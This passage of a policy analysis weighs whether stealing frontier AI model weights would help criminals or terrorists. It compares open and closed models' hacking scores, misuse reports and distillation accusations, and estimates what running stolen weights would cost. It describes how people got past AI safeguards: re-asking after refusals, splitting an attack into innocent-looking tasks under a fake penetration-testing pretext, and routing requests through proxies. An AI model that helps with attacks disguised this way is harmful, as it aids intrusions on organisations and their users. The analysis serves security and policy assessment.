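Some of the tests overlap, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists AISI's tasks and simulated networks among the inputs to its hacking score.

Published models are also cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers, who got around V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. Z.AI has acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

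A criminal who can make do with the frontier of half a year ago therefore has no reason to rob anyone for a model.

### Why an average lag can mislead

The averages are least reliable for the abilities most worth stealing. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and leading developers do not always release their best models, so a model that its developer withholds as too dangerous may never enter the comparison. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus on the public tests. Both problems make the measured lag too short.

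Open models that lag only modestly in hacking overall can also lag much further in a particular skill. An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the best open model at hacking, was given descriptions of 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 made partial progress but never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run code of their choice, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

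K3 did better against the simulated network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

An average lag can also mislead when a closed model makes a sudden jump. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open models kept arriving four to seven months behind the trend, they would take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos, or 7 to 20 months allowing for the full confidence interval. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, but those companies would not necessarily publish them.

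Commentators disagreed about how much this lead mattered. Uren (2026) argued that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. Drew Dennison, of the security company Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude at spotting one common kind of flaw, but told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. The tests of K3 a few weeks later supported Dennison.

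By October, Epoch AI had reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Starting from a fix is much easier than starting from nothing, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. This is still a serious ability for a model that anyone can download.

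In November the testing company Vals found a fairly narrow gap between DeepSeek and a restricted OpenAI model in two simulated break-ins. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of WIRED's story, reports that DeepSeek met 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's model 81%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model. In the harder break-in, which led from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. Tests in which both models do well tend to understate the difference on the hardest work.

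The lag also depends on whether companies keep publishing their models. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. If the Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, the lag would grow even if those models kept improving.

### Ordinary accounts

A criminal can use a current model through a paid account for perhaps $20 to $200 a month, subject to the developer's safeguards. Developers' reports show that some criminals get past those safeguards. In August 2025 Anthropic described one who had used its programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another used Claude to build ransomware whose difficult parts he apparently could not have written himself, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to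 $1,200.

Three months later Anthropic said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. The group broke the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing a client's defences. Criminals without state backing could use the same pretence.

In a less alarming account, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, and that they mostly used its models to do familiar things faster.

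The public evidence about terrorists is thinner and concerns individuals. An American soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him warnings and information that was already on the internet. Federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also asked an AI chat program about explosives. Neither man needed a frontier model or a stolen one.

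Developers say they detect and ban such users, and they evidently catch some. But the extortionist had reached 17 victims before Anthropic's report appeared, and the reports cover only misuse that a developer noticed and chose to publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 it was adding access controls and tools that block or reroute unsafe activity across its systems. These plans and claims don't measure how many criminals the tools stop.

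Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated its own breach in July 2026, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. An attacker blocked by the same safeguards could have switched to GLM-5.2 just as easily.

A criminal with a stolen copy of the weights would avoid all this monitoring. For ordinary fraud and extortion, that advantage is too small to justify a difficult theft. It would matter much more to someone whose requests the developer reliably refuses and no open model can fulfil.

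### Distillation by companies that publish

If a company trains a model on a closed model's answers and then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can get part of the closed model's ability without stealing its weights.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. They spread their requests across developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically when one route was blocked. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that disguise where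 a request comes from. A criminal could presumably buy access through such a proxy too.

The agencies may be overstating distillation's role when they call it the core of these companies' strategy, and they have an interest in defending American companies. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the nearly 15 trillion on which DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, but developers use such answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model considerably. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI trained models on OpenAI's output, so the practice is not limited to China.

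In the most relevant accusation, the agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable, a model Anthropic made to offer the public some of what Mythos could do, and used it to train Kimi K3. Moonshot then published K3's weights. If the agencies are right, anyone who can store those weights gained some of the ability of a guarded American model, even though Moonshot never had that model's weights.

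K3 does not seem to have acquired the most dangerous capability, since it completed none of the 41 browser exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. A model trained this way can learn only from the answers it receives, and a developer that refuses to write exploits for the public supplies few examples to copy. Moonshot also had little time, because Anthropic released Fable in June and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July.

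Distillation adds no extra wait for a criminal, because the measured lag of open models already includes its effect. According to the agencies, some of the open models that Epoch AI and AISI tested owe part of their ability to distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' advice on defending against it, which includes watching for accounts that are active around the clock and giving suspected distillers a weaker model without telling them. If these defences worked, open models might fall further behind, and stealing weights would become more attractive.

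### Running a stolen frontier model

Developers seldom disclose the size of closed models, but Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in. TechInformed reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard disk, and a fast office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in just over three hours.

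Using the file is harder. The chips that run the model must together hold all of it in fast memory, and Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes. The weights alone would fill ten H200s. The model also needs working space, and the chips usually come in servers of eight, so a thief would probably want two servers.

| Stolen model the size of Kimi K3 | Two servers (16 chips) |
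|---|---|
| Rent for a week, at an assumed $4 per chip per hour | About $11,000 |
| Rent for a month | About $46,000 |
| Purchase, at an assumed $40,000 per chip with its share of the server | About $640,000 |

These prices are assumptions, and storing the weights at one byte each would require three servers. A month's rent would pay for about a thousand of AISI's long hacking attempts with GLM-5.2, at $46 per attempt. That comparison favours the published model because many companies can lawfully run it and spread the cost of the machines over many customers, while a thief has to pay for machines even when they are idle.

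Published models also come with help running them. Moonshot recommends three ready-made programs for K3. Public programs might not be able to run a closed model's stolen weights, in which case the thief would need the developer's own software or an engineer who could work out how the weights fit together.

A criminal group in RAND's OC3 class could manage this. A month's rent would be less than 5% of its $1 million budget, and it could recover the money by selling access. It might also avoid paying rent by using someone else's machines without permission, as the people who broke into Fireworks AI did to run their own work.

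A terrorist cell might also be able to afford to rent the chips, especially if it needed the model for only a week. Money would be a smaller obstacle than finding a capable engineer willing to help and renting rare chips under a false name without attracting attention. The cell would more plausibly pay a criminal group that already had the model running. The two would then have some of the same trouble trusting each other as a buyer and seller of uranium.

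### When a weak holder would matter most

Weights would be most worth stealing if the model were far ahead of anything published, its developer had kept the dangerous ability from the public, and safeguards on ordinary accounts worked well. Mythos Preview came close to meeting these conditions in April 2026, although an outside group used it through a contractor's credentials. A partner with a readable, poorly guarded copy would then have been a very attractive target. When the British and American institutes compared K3 with closed American models, they switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. A thief with the weights would have the model in roughly the same condition, without those safeguards.

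Stealing a model uses up part of its lead over open models. RAND allows several months for an OC3 operation. If a group needs three months to steal a model that open models will match after four, it has one month of exclusive use. If open models need 12 months, it has nine, so tripling the lead multiplies the useful period by nine. A group that has already broken into the holder when a new model arrives would lose less time.

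Some abilities might never appear in a published model, and AISI warns that its results on hacking cannot support conclusions about other abilities. If every open developer removed dangerous biology from its training data, for instance, or governments banned publication, a terrorist who wanted a model with that knowledge could not get one by waiting for its release. This case would be the closest to HEU, because theft from a holder would be one of the few routes left.

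Hacking is different because a few months' exclusive use may be enough to do great harm. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing, through which selected companies used Mythos to check their software, found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Criminals with the same model at the time could have found some of these flaws before they were fixed. Exploits can also spread quickly. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit that it had apparently obtained from the NSA. By mid-May the WannaCry attack had used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, although Microsoft had released a fix in March. The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but any criminal could have used the published exploit.

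The 10,000 flaws are probably a poor guide to what a small group could find. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. By comparison, renting 16 chips for six months would cost about $280,000. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that moves data across the internet, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos.

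But a criminal group may need only one good exploit, and 16 chips might well be enough to produce it. The group's chances of finding one would fall as defenders used the same model to find and fix flaws, so a copy stolen in the first month would probably be much more useful to it than one stolen in the sixth.
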